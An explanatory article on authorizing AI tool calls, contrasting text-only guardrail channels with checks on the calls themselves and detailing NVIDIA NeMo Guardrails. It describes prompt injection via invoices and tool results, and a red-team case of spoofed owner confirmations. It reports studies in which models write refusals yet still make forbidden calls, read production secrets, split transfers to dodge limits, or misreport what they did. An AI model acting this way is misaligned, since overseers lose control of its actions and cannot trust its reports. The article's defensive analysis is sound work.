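# Text-only channels and the authorization of AI tool calls

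## How an AI tool call is made, filtered and authorized

A tool call is a structured request, written by an AI model, for other software to do something, such as look up a forecast, send an email or move money between accounts. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, only generate output, so they act on the world through programs that developers connect to them. The executor is the program that runs a call and holds the passwords or keys for it.

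As companies gave models access to mailboxes, databases and payment systems, they put checks between the model and the software that runs its tool calls. Some of these checks evaluate whether the model's text is acceptable, while others determine whether a particular action may go ahead. People often call both "guardrails", and the two are easy to confuse, especially when a check sits on a channel that carries only message text. The question is whether anything sent through such a channel can authorize a tool call. A weather lookup illustrates most of the terms needed to answer it.

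### One weather lookup, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chat application about the weather in Paris. The application sends the model the question and a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description, and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. Here the only tool is `get_weather`, which has one required argument, `city`.

The model can reply in words or ask for the tool. If it asks, its output contains the tool's name and the arguments in JSON, a standard notation for structured data:

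```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Paris"}}
```

The function has not run yet. "Your application, not the model, runs the function", the chip maker NVIDIA explains in *Tool Calling*, from the manual for its guardrails software. The application finds the named function in its own code and passes it the word "Paris", and the function queries a weather service. The application then sends the model a second request containing the result (18 degrees and cloudy, in NVIDIA's example), the conversation so far and an identifier that links the result to the call. It has to resend the conversation because the interface in this example keeps no memory between requests. The model then either writes a sentence for the user or requests another tool, in which case the process repeats.

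The main model vendors describe the same loop. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides it into five steps. Anthropic's *How tool use works* reduces it to a single while loop, in which the application runs the requested tool and returns the result as long as the model's response stops at a tool request. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic's own servers run the code, and the search has usually finished by the time the developer's application receives the response. In every case, the developer's or the vendor's software runs the tool, not the model.

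In the simplest version of the loop, the code runs the call without checking whether it is authorized. OpenAI's sample code for its GPT-6 Astra model goes through the model's output item by item. If an item is a function call and its name matches the one function in the example, a horoscope generator, the code unpacks the arguments and runs it. It doesn't check who the user is or what that user may do. Another OpenAI sample has two functions, one that fetches the weather and one that sends an email. The code raises an error if the name is unknown and runs the function if the name is known, so sending an email requires only the same name check as fetching the weather.

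This is teaching code and shouldn't be read as OpenAI's security advice, but it shows the default. The model's proposal works as permission because nothing in the loop distinguishes the two. OpenAI does recommend a "strict mode", which makes a call's arguments fit the schema, but a `send_email` call that fits the schema can still send the wrong text to the wrong person.

### The same output on two transports

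The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect tools. An application that follows it can get a list of tools from any MCP server and then call them. Anthropic released MCP as an open-source framework in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes it as the de facto standard for AI-driven services, and the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

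The NSA also gives a weather example. A developer sets up a small server that returns the weather for a location, and puts no restrictions on it because a forecast seems harmless. Later, someone repurposes the server to handle sensitive data about the people or assets at that location. The loop is unchanged and still runs whatever the model emits.

A transport is the channel and message format by which a model's output, or a check on it, reaches the next component. MCP uses the word a little more narrowly. In the specification's chapter on transports, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a transport determines how messages are framed and delivered, but not what they mean. A `get_weather` call therefore means the same thing on either of the protocol's two standard transports. With one, the application starts the server as a subprocess and the two exchange lines of text. With the other,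 each message travels as a web request.

Other channels don't carry the call at all. In the structured format that NVIDIA shows, the model's turn has separate fields for text and for tool calls. When the model calls a tool to get the weather in Paris, the text field is empty and the tool-call field holds the call's identifier, the tool's name and the arguments. Software that receives both fields can find the call, check it and run it. A text-only transport delivers only the message text, so the recipient would get an empty message. If the model had also written "Let me check the weather in Paris", the recipient would know roughly what the model was trying to do, but not which tool it had called or with which arguments.

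Because JSON is text, a model could write a whole tool call into its message, and the receiving software could extract it. Anthropic advises against this design, saying that if a developer is writing a pattern-matching rule to extract a decision from the model's prose, that decision should have been a tool call. Prose has no reliable mark that separates a call the model is making from one it is quoting, explaining or warning against. In a structured response, anything in the tool-call field is a call, though it is still only a proposal.

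MCP does not allow text-only transports. Developers may build their own transports, but these must preserve the protocol's message format. Information is lost outside the protocol, for instance when a developer sends only the text of a response to a checking service.

An authorization check may read only part of a tool call, even when the transport carries all of it. Since the July 2026 revision, MCP's web requests must repeat the tool's name in a header, a label on the outside of the message, so that a gateway can route and authorize requests without opening the body. A gateway that reads only the headers gets `get_weather` but not "Paris", unless the server's developer has marked the city to be copied into a header too. The tool's name is probably enough to authorize a forecast, but for a payment it would leave out the amount and the recipient.

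### Two questions about one call

A content filter classifies text or other content as acceptable or not. Authorization is a decision that a party may perform a given action on a given resource under stated conditions. In a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues explain that such a decision can be based on attributes of the subject, the object and the requested operation, and sometimes of the surrounding conditions. For the weather lookup, the subject might be the assistant acting for one employee, the object the company's paid weather account, the operation a single query, and the condition that this month's quota has not run out.

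Filtering and authorization can give different results. No filter would flag the sentence "Here is the file you asked for", but if the file is the payroll and the recipient works for a competitor, the sender had no right to send it. A filter may also flag a manager's rude email even though she is authorized to use the account she sent it from.

Whether a request is authorized can also change while its wording stays the same, for example when an administrator withdraws a permission. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, list several ways an approval can become outdated: evidence expires, a new policy version replaces the old one, or somebody modifies the action after the decision. They also point out that an assistant interprets the request, turns it into a plan and turns the plan into calls, so the final call can differ materially from what the user asked for. Checking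 the user's words or the plan therefore doesn't check the call itself.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, introduced in an April 2026 post, is open-source software that sits between an application and its MCP servers and checks each tool call against written rules. Microsoft describes authorization as a question: may this agent invoke this tool, with these arguments, at this time? It says the toolkit governs what agents do and doesn't filter what models say, and it refers anyone who wants filtering to a different product, Azure AI Content Safety. However, the toolkit also checks what tool servers send back against content policies. One product can run both kinds of check, but passing one doesn't indicate whether the other would pass.

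According to Microsoft, plain MCP has no built-in checkpoint for authorizing tool calls, and the NSA notes that authorization in MCP is optional. Both statements predate the July revision. The current chapter on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires servers to implement "proper access controls" and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. The revision also tightened the rules by which clients and login services identify each other. This helps establish who is calling, but each server's developer must still work out whether that caller may make a particular call with particular arguments.

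### Deciding, enforcing and being fooled

Access control, a field much older than language models, has standard terms for the parts of an authorization system. NIST's *Glossary* defines a policy decision point as the component that computes access decisions from the applicable policies. A policy enforcement point carries out those decisions when requests come in. In the weather example, the decision point is a rules service that answers "permit" or "deny", and the enforcement point is the gateway that forwards or drops the call. If no gateway acts on a "deny", the decision is logged but the call isn't blocked.

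A reference monitor is an enforcement mechanism that nothing can get around. NIST's security control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-25 Reference Monitor*, requires it to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The classic example is the part of an operating system that checks every attempt to open a file. The requirement that the monitor always be invoked is hard to meet with AI agents. If the assistant can also open a command line on the machine where the weather key is stored, it can query the service directly, so the gateway is not a reference monitor, however good its rules are.

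Enforcement can also work as designed and still fail to prevent misuse. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. Lecture slides hosted by the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain the failure. The compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file because it recorded usage there, but ordinary users did not. An attacker named the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

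A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. An executor could easily be one, because it holds the company's key, and the service it calls receives a valid key but no information about who requested the call. MCP's guidance for tool designers covers a similar danger, using the example of an online shopping basket that the model refers to by an identifier. Under that guidance, for servers that identify their callers, the identifier is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's right to the basket on every call.

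In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions into material that the model will read as data, such as a web page, a document or a tool's result, and the model follows them as if the user or the developer had given them. Because the tool-call loop returns every result to the model before it picks its next step, instructions in one result can influence later calls. For example, instructions in a weather report could lead the model to call for an email that nobody requested, and in the simplest loop the executor would send it with genuine credentials. The NSA describes the same problem in chains of agents, where one agent's output becomes another's input.

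An easy defence is to write rules into the model's instructions and trust it to follow them. Microsoft tested this on 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 legitimate, and reports a policy violation rate of 26.67 percent on the adversarial ones. Microsoft ran the test internally and has a toolkit to promote. It published the method, but its post cites no outside replication. I wouldn't apply the rate to other models or attacks.

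 The result does support a narrower point, which is that a model's obedience is a poor place to put a security boundary.

A check outside the model can block a harmful call even if the model has followed injected instructions, but only if its rules forbid that call. A policy that lets the assistant email anyone will also allow an email prompted by an injection. Microsoft's toolkit checks each call separately, and the company acknowledges that it does not yet catch a harmful sequence of individually permitted calls. Some designers also tie each decision to one exact action in a verifiable record called an action certificate.

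## A bank payment seen only as text

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent writes "I will pay invoice 4471 as agreed" and, in the same turn, emits a tool call for the bank payment. This is a constructed example, with two versions that differ only in the call:

```json
{"name": "pay_invoice", "arguments": {"invoice": "4471", "amount": 500, "account": "A-118"}}
{"name": "pay_invoice", "arguments": {"invoice": "4471", "amount": 5000, "account": "B-902"}}
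```

In one version, the agent pays 500 dollars to the account the company and the supplier agreed on. In the other, it pays 5,000 dollars to an account nobody at the company has ever used. The company permits the first payment and forbids the second.

The model might make the forbidden call because it misread a figure or followed a prompt injection in the invoice. *ClawSafety* (2026), a benchmark of such injections, warns that one successful attack can redirect a financial transaction. The executor's bank key works equally well for the permitted payment and the forbidden one.

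This example also has a rail, which is a check at a fixed point in the traffic to or from a model. The rail is on a text-only transport, so it receives the sentence about invoice 4471 but not the tool call. The call reaches the executor by another route, and the executor runs it if the rail returns "allow".

### Why no rule can separate the two payments

Let x be the agent's complete output, including both text and call, in the permitted version, and let y be the same for the forbidden version. Let v(x) be the part of x that the rail receives. Here v keeps only the sentence, which is identical in both versions, so v(x) = v(y).

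The rail's output depends only on its input, so it can be written as a rule f applied to that input. The output is f(v(x)) for the permitted payment and f(v(y)) for the forbidden one. Because v(x) and v(y) are equal, the outputs are too. If the rail allows both payments, 5,000 dollars goes to a stranger, and if it blocks both, the supplier doesn't get paid. No rule based on v can therefore decide both cases correctly, however good the classifier is.

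Randomizing the decision doesn't help either. If the rail allows this sentence with probability p, it wrongly allows the 5,000 payment with probability p and wrongly blocks the 500 payment with probability 1 − p. The two error rates always add up to one, which is no better than guessing. A good accuracy score can hide the problem. If 999 of every 1,000 payments announced in these words are fine, a rail that allows everything is right 99.9 percent of the time but never stops a bad payment.

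The argument applies to a particular v, which covers everything the rail receives. A rail that also receives the earlier conversation has a different v, and a hidden instruction in the invoice might reveal the forbidden payment, though there may be nothing to find if the model simply misread a figure. Text filters are still useful for catching abusive or fraudulent messages, because they receive the whole message they are checking. A gateway that reads only the tool's name has the same problem as the text-only rail, since it receives `pay_invoice` for both payments.

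In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) asked 15 language models to approve or refuse an agent's email. All 15 approved it when they read the agent's own description of it, and all 15 refused it when they read a summary built from the actual call, which showed an extra recipient. The test covered only one scenario, and the researchers were evaluating their own approval gateway, but the models were the same in both conditions and only the information they received changed.

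### Models that refuse and call anyway

Several studies from 2026 looked at cases where a model writes a refusal and emits the forbidden call anyway. Because of such cases, the logic matters in practice, even if a model's text is usually a fair guide to what the model is doing.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. They gave the models mock tools in six regulated fields, including finance, and requested actions that each field's rules forbid. Most of the requests used known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. Fixed code compared each tool call with a list of forbidden actions, and a pattern matcher checked the model's final message for refusals.

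Some models ran under a system prompt that told them to verify that every action was authorized, yet 219 of roughly 4,500 runs combined a written refusal with a forbidden call. Among runs with a written refusal, the share that also made a forbidden call ranged from 1.0 percent for Claude to 31.3 percent for DeepSeek. Under a system prompt that urged the models to call tools proactively, Claude's rate was 7.2 percent and GPT-5.2's was 79.3 percent, or 211 of 266 refusals.

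Cartagena and Teixeira scored the message that came after the tool calls had finished, so a model may have fetched the data before declining to share it. Declining at that point is a partial defence for a data lookup but no defence for a bank transfer, because the money has already left. The mock tools also returned data to any caller, which real systems often don't, and the scoring used an enforcement library from Cartagena's own project. The runs took place on two days in February 2026, so the rates apply only to the models and prompts tested.

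The basic pattern has turned up elsewhere, though. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open-weight models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool for fetching the page. The models wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6 percent of their tool calls. The figure ranged from zero for Mistral-7B to 46.6 percent for Mistral-Nemo-12B. This is a share of calls, whereas Cartagena and Teixeira's percentages are shares of refusals, so the two are not directly comparable. The tool could only read pages, and Nawal and colleagues leave payments to future work. They conclude that a written refusal does not prove that the model withheld the call.

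They also found that text and calls are somewhat related. After they trained the models on plain-text refusals without any tool calls, the rate of harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 percentage points in three models, which kept nearly all their ordinary tool use. The other four lost some or all of their ability to use the tool normally. So a refusal carries some information about the call. A filter can use that information, but it is a weak basis for releasing a particular payment.

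Two other studies are easy to confuse with these, but they compare separate runs. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models for something harmful in plain chat, then made a matched request with tools available. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, 10 to 52 percent led to an unsafe call in the matched run, and up to 66 percent did when the prompt applied pressure. The wording changed along with the tools, so the tools may not account for the whole gap. Gupta and colleagues describe *Mind the GAP* as having the same two-run design, but Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text and the calls of a single run.

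The study closest to the invoice is Yu, Carroll and Bentley's *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026). Its simulated bank limited each transfer to 1,000 dollars and banned splitting larger sums. With tools, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B broke the rules, or tried to, in 0 to 85 percent of runs, depending on the model and scenario. Without tools, Mistral still gave rule-breaking advice in 2 percent of runs in one type of scenario and 18 percent in two others, according to the results section, although the abstract reports perfect compliance for both models.

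In one of the paper's examples, a model without tools refused to move 2,000 dollars because of the limit. With tools, it split the sum into two transfers of 1,000 dollars. It also announced the split in its text, so a text filter could have caught it. Text sometimes reveals the action, but a filter can't tell from the text alone whether it does in a given case.

Nobody has settled why models behave like this. Cartagena and Teixeira suspect that safety training mostly shapes what models write, and that models choose tools through partly separate processing. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusal behaviour shifts once a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it.

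*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied three open-weight models that could label an action "BLOCK" and still prefer it to the alternatives. The researchers altered the models' internal activity to push the label towards "BLOCK". This shifted the preference for the action by at most 3.6 percent of the shift they got by altering the action choice directly at the same strength. They measured preference scores and did not run any tools. If the result holds for working agents, asking a model to judge its own payment in words would do little to control the payment.

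### Printing the arguments, or asking a person

The agent could put the missing facts into the text by writing "I will pay 5,000 dollars to account B-902 for invoice 4471". The rail could then distinguish the two payments if the sentence were true, but the check would depend on the model's own description of its call. In some of the GPT-5.2 runs in *Mind the GAP*, the model's text had "REDACTED" in place of personal data, while the arguments of its call contained the real values.

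Accounts that agents write afterwards have the same weakness. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user complaints, found 679 reports (10.3 percent of its collection) of agents misstating what they had done. In one, an agent claimed to have updated 15 files but had missed one. Because these are users' own accounts, they are weak evidence of how often this happens. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that when agents departed from their written plans, the sequence of steps in their reports was closer to the plan than to what they had actually done. In the invoice example, "as agreed" could likewise describe the plan rather than the actual payment.

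Ordinary software can instead print the arguments straight from the call, so the rail doesn't rely on the model's wording. But the printed text goes to the rail while the call goes to the executor, and a bug or an attacker can change the call after the rail has answered. Something has to bind the text to the call, such as a digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if any argument changes. Alternatively, a gateway can store the call and run only the stored copy.

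*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a web browser. Whoever writes a web page can put any label on a button, but the form behind the button determines where the money goes. The design therefore builds the approval prompt from the form and checks the action again when the browser submits it.

Even when the text is accurate and bound, the rail can read "B-902" but can't determine from the message which account the company agreed on. For that it needs the supplier's record from a source the agent can't edit. The rail is then comparing structured arguments with company records, so "text-only" no longer describes it well.

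Perhaps a person should approve the call by typing "yes, approve" when the agent asks in the chat. This is sensible if the person knows what they are approving, but the executor receives the approval as another piece of text, and has to determine who wrote it, which call it refers to and how long it is valid.

The most obvious difficulty is establishing who sent a message. Kodathala and colleagues describe an earlier red-team exercise, in which testers deliberately attacked working agents. One agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner. In the same exercise, somebody changed their display name to the owner's, and the agent treated them as the owner. An application can deal with this by logging users in and attaching the verified identity to the message, but the identity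 then comes from the login system, not the text.

Even a verified "yes" from the finance manager could apply to either payment, because the message she read and agreed to was "I will pay invoice 4471 as agreed". Her approval can also go out of date. If she approves on Monday and the agent pays on Friday, the supplier may have cancelled the invoice in between. If the software treats her "yes" as valid for the rest of the conversation, the agent could pay twice.

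European payment law already addresses part of this problem, and Kodathala and colleagues use it as their model. For remote payments, the code that authenticates the payer must be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer has to see both, and a change to either one makes the code invalid. Kodathala and colleagues adapt this rule into a two-part test for AI agents. An approval protects an action only if someone who has taken over the agent can't produce the approval and the approval is tied to the exact action that runs. They tested only simulated approvers and language models, so their work doesn't show how carefully people would read an approval prompt.

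A chat message can still start a sound approval. When the manager types "yes", the application checks her login, opens a form showing the stored call with its amount and account, and records her decision about that call. The executor relies on that record rather than on her chat message.

### When text does carry authority

A text channel can still deliver permission. Suppose a payment service examines and approves the 500 payment, then signs a certificate that names the invoice, amount, account and expiry time. The service encodes the certificate as a string of letters and digits and sends it through a text-only channel. This can work because the executor treats the string differently from a sentence.

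The executor parses the string and verifies the signature with the service's public key. It compares the certificate with the call it is about to run and checks the expiry time. Finally, it redeems the certificate for one execution and marks it as used, which requires a stored record of past redemptions. If the agent attaches the certificate to the 5,000 payment, the comparison fails and the executor runs nothing.

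The same-text argument still holds in this example. The payment service, which had the call and the authority to decide, told the two payments apart. The executor then did the same with the call and the certificate. The channel only moved the string between them, as an email or a sheet of paper could have.

The text-only rail could issue its own certificates by holding a signing key and signing a statement that "I will pay invoice 4471 as agreed" passed its filter. The signature would be genuine, but it would be equally valid next to either payment, so an executor that accepted it as permission would allow whatever payment accompanied it. Text can therefore carry a credential, but a check that receives only prose cannot create one for a particular payment, because it has no access to the payment it would be authorizing.

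A real credential can also be too broad. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) of APort Technologies presents the Open Agent Passport, a signed credential written as ordinary JSON text. Software verifies its signature on every tool call. The paper's example passport allows payments of up to 5,000 dollars per transaction, and its example rule denies only amounts above that limit, so both versions of the invoice payment would pass on amount alone. Somebody must still establish that the account named in the payment should receive it. Wu and colleagues draw a related contrast between authorization whose scope a verifier can check and "an informal statement that an action was approved".

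### Credentials that pass through the chat

Pasting a credential, such as a code, into an agent's conversation is risky because the application resends the conversation to the model's vendor at every later step. Copies may also remain in the application's logs, the vendor's logs and any tool that receives the conversation.

How much this matters depends on the credential. Anyone who holds a password or bank key can use it. A one-time code expires sooner, but an ordinary one contains nothing about the payment it is meant for, so an agent under an attacker's control can read it in the chat and use it for a different call. According to Kodathala and colleagues, a code that the agent can read offers no protection against that agent, and neither does a login key stored on the agent's machine.

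Models may also request secrets that no one has pasted into the conversation. In one *Mind the GAP* run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the prompt as a jailbreak, wrote in its reasoning that it should not help bypass security measures, and then called a tool to read four production secrets, including a database password. It reasoned that the tools' own access controls would handle any problem. An enforcement layer blocked the calls. If the tool had returned the password, it would have entered the conversation as a tool result.

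A certificate for one exact payment is much less useful to a thief. Someone who copies the certificate for invoice 4471 can only send 500 dollars to the supplier's agreed account, and can't do even that if the executor has already recorded the redemption. The certificate may still reveal the account and the amount to anyone who can read the logs. A model copying the long string can also get a character wrong, and then the signature check fails and the supplier waits for the money.

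It is usually better to keep the certificate out of the conversation. The application can store it and give the model a short reference, which the executor uses to fetch the certificate directly. Anyone who finds the reference in a log has only an identifier for the payment, and the executor still has to verify everything else.

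## NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails: checks on messages and checks on tool calls

The rail in the invoice example is invented, but many real checks receive just as little information. NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for putting checks around a language model. Some of its rails read only messages, while others read tool calls. Red Hat also includes the toolkit in OpenShift AI, its platform for running models, as the company's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes.

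NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five kinds of rail. Input rails check the user's message before the model receives it, and output rails check the model's reply before the user sees it. Retrieval rails filter documents fetched for the model, dialog rails steer the conversation, and execution rails check tool calls, their arguments and their results. Input and output rails are the most common. Of the 87 ready-made checks counted in NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support*, 70 apply to messages going in or out and only six apply to a tool call or its result. NVIDIA counts two structural validators for tool traffic separately.

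The toolkit has two engines. LLMRails, the default, runs rules that developers write in Colang, NVIDIA's language for describing conversations, and can call a developer's own Python code. IORails is a newer, faster engine that runs most of the ready-made checks directly. IORails first appeared in version 0.21.0, with checks on messages only, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026) dates that version to 12 March 2026. NVIDIA added checks on tool calls later and still calls them experimental. The current release is 0.24.1.

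### What each rail receives in IORails

NVIDIA documents a fixed order for each request:

| Step | What it receives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-result validation | The conversation, including any tool results the application is returning | Whether each result matches an earlier call |
| Input rails | The user's message | Whether the text is acceptable |
| Model call | The conversation and the list of tools | Nothing |
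| Tool-call validation | The name and arguments of each call, and the list of tools | Whether the tool is on the list and the arguments fit its schema |
| Output rails | The text of the model's reply | Whether the text is acceptable |

The IORails engine has the whole response in memory, including the tool calls, but it passes its ready-made message checks only two values from the conversation, the user's message and the model's message. An output rail that uses these checks is therefore on a text-only transport.

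If a response contains tool calls and no text, IORails skips the text output rails, since there is no text to classify. If a developer has set up output rails but no tool rails, a response containing only a tool call for the weather in Paris, for example, goes straight to the application without any check.

When a reply is streamed, the user sees the text as the model writes it. IORails passes the text on as it arrives, collects the fragments of the tool call, and validates the call after the stream ends. If validation fails, the application receives an error instead of the call, but the user may already have read a sentence such as "I'm sending the file now".

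### What tool-call validation tests

Local code validates tool calls without calling a model. It compares each call with the tools that the application declared, either in the request or in the configuration file, and blocks the response at the first violation.

A call must name a tool that the application declared. If the application declared only `get_weather`, a call to `delete_database` fails. The arguments must also fit the tool's schema, which is written in a standard notation called JSON Schema, so a `get_weather` call without a required city fails too. A tool declared without parameters must receive no arguments. If the schema is invalid, the rail blocks the call because it can't check the arguments. Calls that can't be parsed also fail, which is the right default for a security check.

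The rules are looser for hosted tools, such as a web search that the model vendor runs on its own servers. IORails allows these by type and does not check their arguments, because the vendor determines the form of the call. A search containing a customer's account number would therefore pass.

Models do invent tool names and omit required fields, and these tests catch those mistakes before the tool runs. How much they catch also depends on how carefully the developer writes the schema. JSON Schema allows arguments that a schema doesn't mention unless the schema sets `additionalProperties` to false. If a mail tool's schema lacks that setting, a call with an extra `bcc` argument could pass, and the executor's code would determine whether anyone received the hidden copy.

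### A valid email to the wrong person

Suppose an office assistant has a mail tool with this schema for its arguments:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "to": {"type": "string"},
    "subject": {"type": "string"},
    "attachment": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["to", "subject"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The model then makes this call:

```json
{"name": "send_email",
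 "arguments": {"to": "sales@rival.example",
               "subject": "The file you asked for",
               "attachment": "payroll.xlsx"}}
```

The call passes every structural test because the tool is on the list, both required arguments are present, all three arguments are strings, and there are no extras. So the tests don't stop it from sending the company's payroll to a competitor. An output rail wouldn't stop it either, whether the model wrote nothing or "Here is the file you asked for".

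Schema validity means that the executor can interpret the call. Permission depends on facts outside the call, such as who may receive the file. The two payments for invoice 4471 also both pass validation, because 500 and 5,000 are both numbers, and "A-118" and "B-902" are both strings. Unlike the text-only rail, tool-call validation receives the values that differ between the payments, but it has no rule for treating the payments differently.

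A schema can contain such a rule, because JSON Schema lets a developer list the allowed values of an argument or set a maximum for a number. An application can declare its tools with each request, so it could look up which addresses the current user may write to and put only those in the schema. IORails would then block the rival's address. The application makes the authorization decision when it builds the list, and the rail enforces it. This method works for short, stable lists but is awkward for conditions such as "this invoice has not already been paid", which may stop being true between the declaration and the call.

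### Matching a result to a call

IORails also checks each tool result that the application returns, before the model reads it. Each result must carry the identifier of an earlier call in the conversation, and each call may have only one result. The result must name the same tool as the call, and its content must have an accepted format.

This check shows that the request is internally consistent, but not that the weather service returned a result or that the model made the call. IORails gets both the call and the result from the application, which resends the conversation each time. A faulty or compromised application could therefore invent a call with the identifier `call_7` and a result with the same identifier, and pass the check. NVIDIA acknowledges that the check tests consistency within a request, not provenance.

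NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library*, a guide for the older engine, shows how easy this is. In one example, the developer writes a complete exchange by hand in code, including two tool calls, their identifiers and both results, and then asks the model for a final answer. This is a legitimate way to supply results that the application already has. The same exchange, written in the format IORails expects, would also pass the linkage check.

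Verifying where a result came from would require evidence from outside the conversation, such as a signature from the weather service or the engine's own record of the calls it had allowed. Even a genuine result can contain an injected instruction, and IORails's structural validator does not check the content for safety.

LLMRails checks less by default, since its input rails do not check tool results. NVIDIA demonstrates the problem with a stock-price assistant whose client database returns "BOMB ME" as a customer's identifier. The assistant typically repeats the phrase to the user when it has no rails or only input rails, but the user gets a refusal once an output rail is added. NVIDIA therefore recommends output rails, which is reasonable advice for an assistant that only replies to users. The rail works here because the model copies the bad content into its reply, but an injected instruction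 could instead lead to a tool call with no reply.

### How a typing error can turn the checks off

A developer turns on tool-call validation by writing its exact name, `tool call validation`, in a configuration file. If the developer types `tool calls validation` instead, IORails doesn't recognize the name, so the wrapper that selects an engine selects LLMRails for the whole configuration and logs a warning. None of the IORails tool checks then run.

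This can also happen without a typing error. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, IORails rejects configurations that use Colang 2, a custom model object, or retrieval or dialog rails. So a colleague who adds document retrieval to a working assistant could switch off tool-call validation without changing any tool settings.

One setting prevents the fallback:

```python
rails = Guardrails(config, require_iorails=True)
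```

With it, the program raises an error at startup if the configuration is unsuitable. Anyone who relies on the tool checks should use it, because people will notice an assistant that fails to start but may miss a warning in a log.

NVIDIA's documentation makes one such mistake more likely. Its tool-calling guide puts the two validators in sections named `tool_output` and `tool_input`, but its newer compatibility list gives only `tool_call` and `tool_result` as section names for tool checks in IORails. A developer who copies the guide's example could trigger the fallback unless the installed version accepts both sets of names.

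An application can also turn off either tool check for a single request by setting an option. This is useful for testing, but any code that can set the option can avoid the check, so IORails doesn't meet the requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked.

The tool checks also work with only one message format, OpenAI's Chat Completions. They do not yet cover OpenAI's newer Responses API or the formats used by Anthropic, Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock.

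A more basic limit is that IORails never runs a tool. It returns the call to the application. In NVIDIA's example, that call has the ordinary OpenAI form, with no signature or digest for the executor to verify. The executor therefore relies on the application to send the model's response through IORails and leave the call unchanged afterwards.

Another NVIDIA product, NeMo Relay, places the check closer to execution. Relay is a runtime that can run an agent's model and tool calls itself, so it can block a tool call before it runs. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails Plugin* describes how to attach Guardrails checks to these calls. Coverage depends on the set-up, and the mode that calls a remote Guardrails service lacks one of the two tool checks.

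Red Hat, by contrast, warns that its chat endpoint may modify or drop parts of a request or response, and suggests that developers who need tool calling send requests to the model and to a separate checking endpoint. That endpoint can only check what the application sends it. Red Hat says developers can send tool payloads there, but NVIDIA describes its own equivalent functions as running input and output rails but no tool rails. NVIDIA's newer compatibility list includes checks for tool calls and tool results outside generation, so this gap may be closing.

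### Writing a real authorization check

LLMRails has no built-in equivalent of IORails's tool-call validator, but since version 0.17.0, released in October 2025, developers have been able to write custom rails for tool calls and tool results. These rails can call any Python function, including one that queries the company's records.

*Execution Rails* (Oza, 2026) gives a worked example from the security company Rubrik, built on version 0.21. An agent pays suppliers' invoices, and a fraudster sends an invoice with a line asking the company to change the supplier's bank details to a new account number. Oza argues that Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text, would pass the invoice as safe because real suppliers write such sentences too.

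The defence consists of two Python rules. One refuses every attempt by the agent to change bank details. The other allows a payment only if the supplier is in the company's records, its bank details have not changed in the past 30 days, and the amount is below $50,000. A checkpoint in the agent's loop calls these rules before each tool runs. In Oza's demonstration, the agent acted on the invoice when it ran without the rules, but adding them blocked both its calls. The defence took about thirty lines of extra code.

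A vendor ran the demonstration on a hypothetical company and a single fraudulent invoice, so it provides little evidence of how often the rules would fail elsewhere. But the design fully qualifies as an authorization check, because it tests the exact call against records that the invoice's sender can't edit.

It would still need changes for invoice 4471. If the supplier is known, its record hasn't changed and 5,000 dollars is below the threshold, the forbidden payment passes all three tests, because Oza's tests, as described, do not compare the account in the call with the account on file. That may be harmless in Oza's system, where accounts are changed through a separate tool that the rules always block. In the invoice example the account is an argument of the payment, so the rule would have to look up A-118 and refuse anything else. It would also have to check whether somebody has already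 paid the invoice, and on whose behalf the agent is acting.

Oza calls these execution rails. NVIDIA now uses that term for checks on custom Python actions and covers the model's own tool calls under tool rails, which can confuse anyone comparing Oza's terms with NVIDIA's. IORails can't run custom Python actions, so one configuration can't use both the IORails schema validator and Oza's payment rules. A developer who chooses LLMRails has to write the schema check as well.

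NVIDIA has begun to narrow this gap. Its compatibility list includes checks that developers can attach to a tool by name, which run only on IORails. One matches patterns in the arguments. Another evaluates expressions in the Common Expression Language, a small language for writing rules, so a developer could require that every recipient's address end in the company's domain. If IORails can't run a configuration that contains such checks, the program raises an error instead of falling back. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for 0.24.0 and 0.24.1 do not list the feature among their highlights, so it may not be in every current installation.

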